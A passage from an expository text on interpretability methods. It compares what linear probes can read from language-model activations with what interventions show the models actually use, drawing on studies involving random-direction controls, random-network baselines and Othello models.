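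Other interventions have produced results more favorable to probes. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for whether the subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text, but it made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences designed to test this. Probes therefore sometimes find features that a model uses, but confirming this requires an intervention.

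### Random directions and random networks

Recent studies of larger models have also found a difference between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes that were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activations along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and changing 16 directions at once did not produce a selective effect either.

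Interventions need controls as much as probes do. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deletes the direction a probe finds and compares the damage with that from deleting each of 200 random directions. Deleting any direction along which the activations vary a lot is likely to do damage, so the paper uses random directions whose variance is within 20% of that of the probe's direction. Deleting the probe's direction did more damage than deleting any of the 200, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. But the concept sometimes survived, so a researcher should train a new probe after the deletion before claiming to have removed the concept.

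If changing a concept's direction in a trained network affects the output more than changing random directions does, that direction matters more to the output than others like it. This doesn't show that training made the concept readable. A higher probe score on the trained network than on random networks does show that, but not that the direction matters to the output. Few experiments seem to include both a random-network baseline and an intervention. Li and colleagues included both in their work on Othello. They found that the trained network encoded disc colours better than its untrained copy, and that editing those colours changed the moves it predicted.

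In 2025, Sutter and colleagues ran interventions on random networks as well as trained ones. With a flexible enough alignment map, swapping activations between runs succeeded every time on random Pythia models that could not do the task. Editing a direction taken from a simple probe is far less prone to this problem, because the probe is not trained to make the edit succeed.
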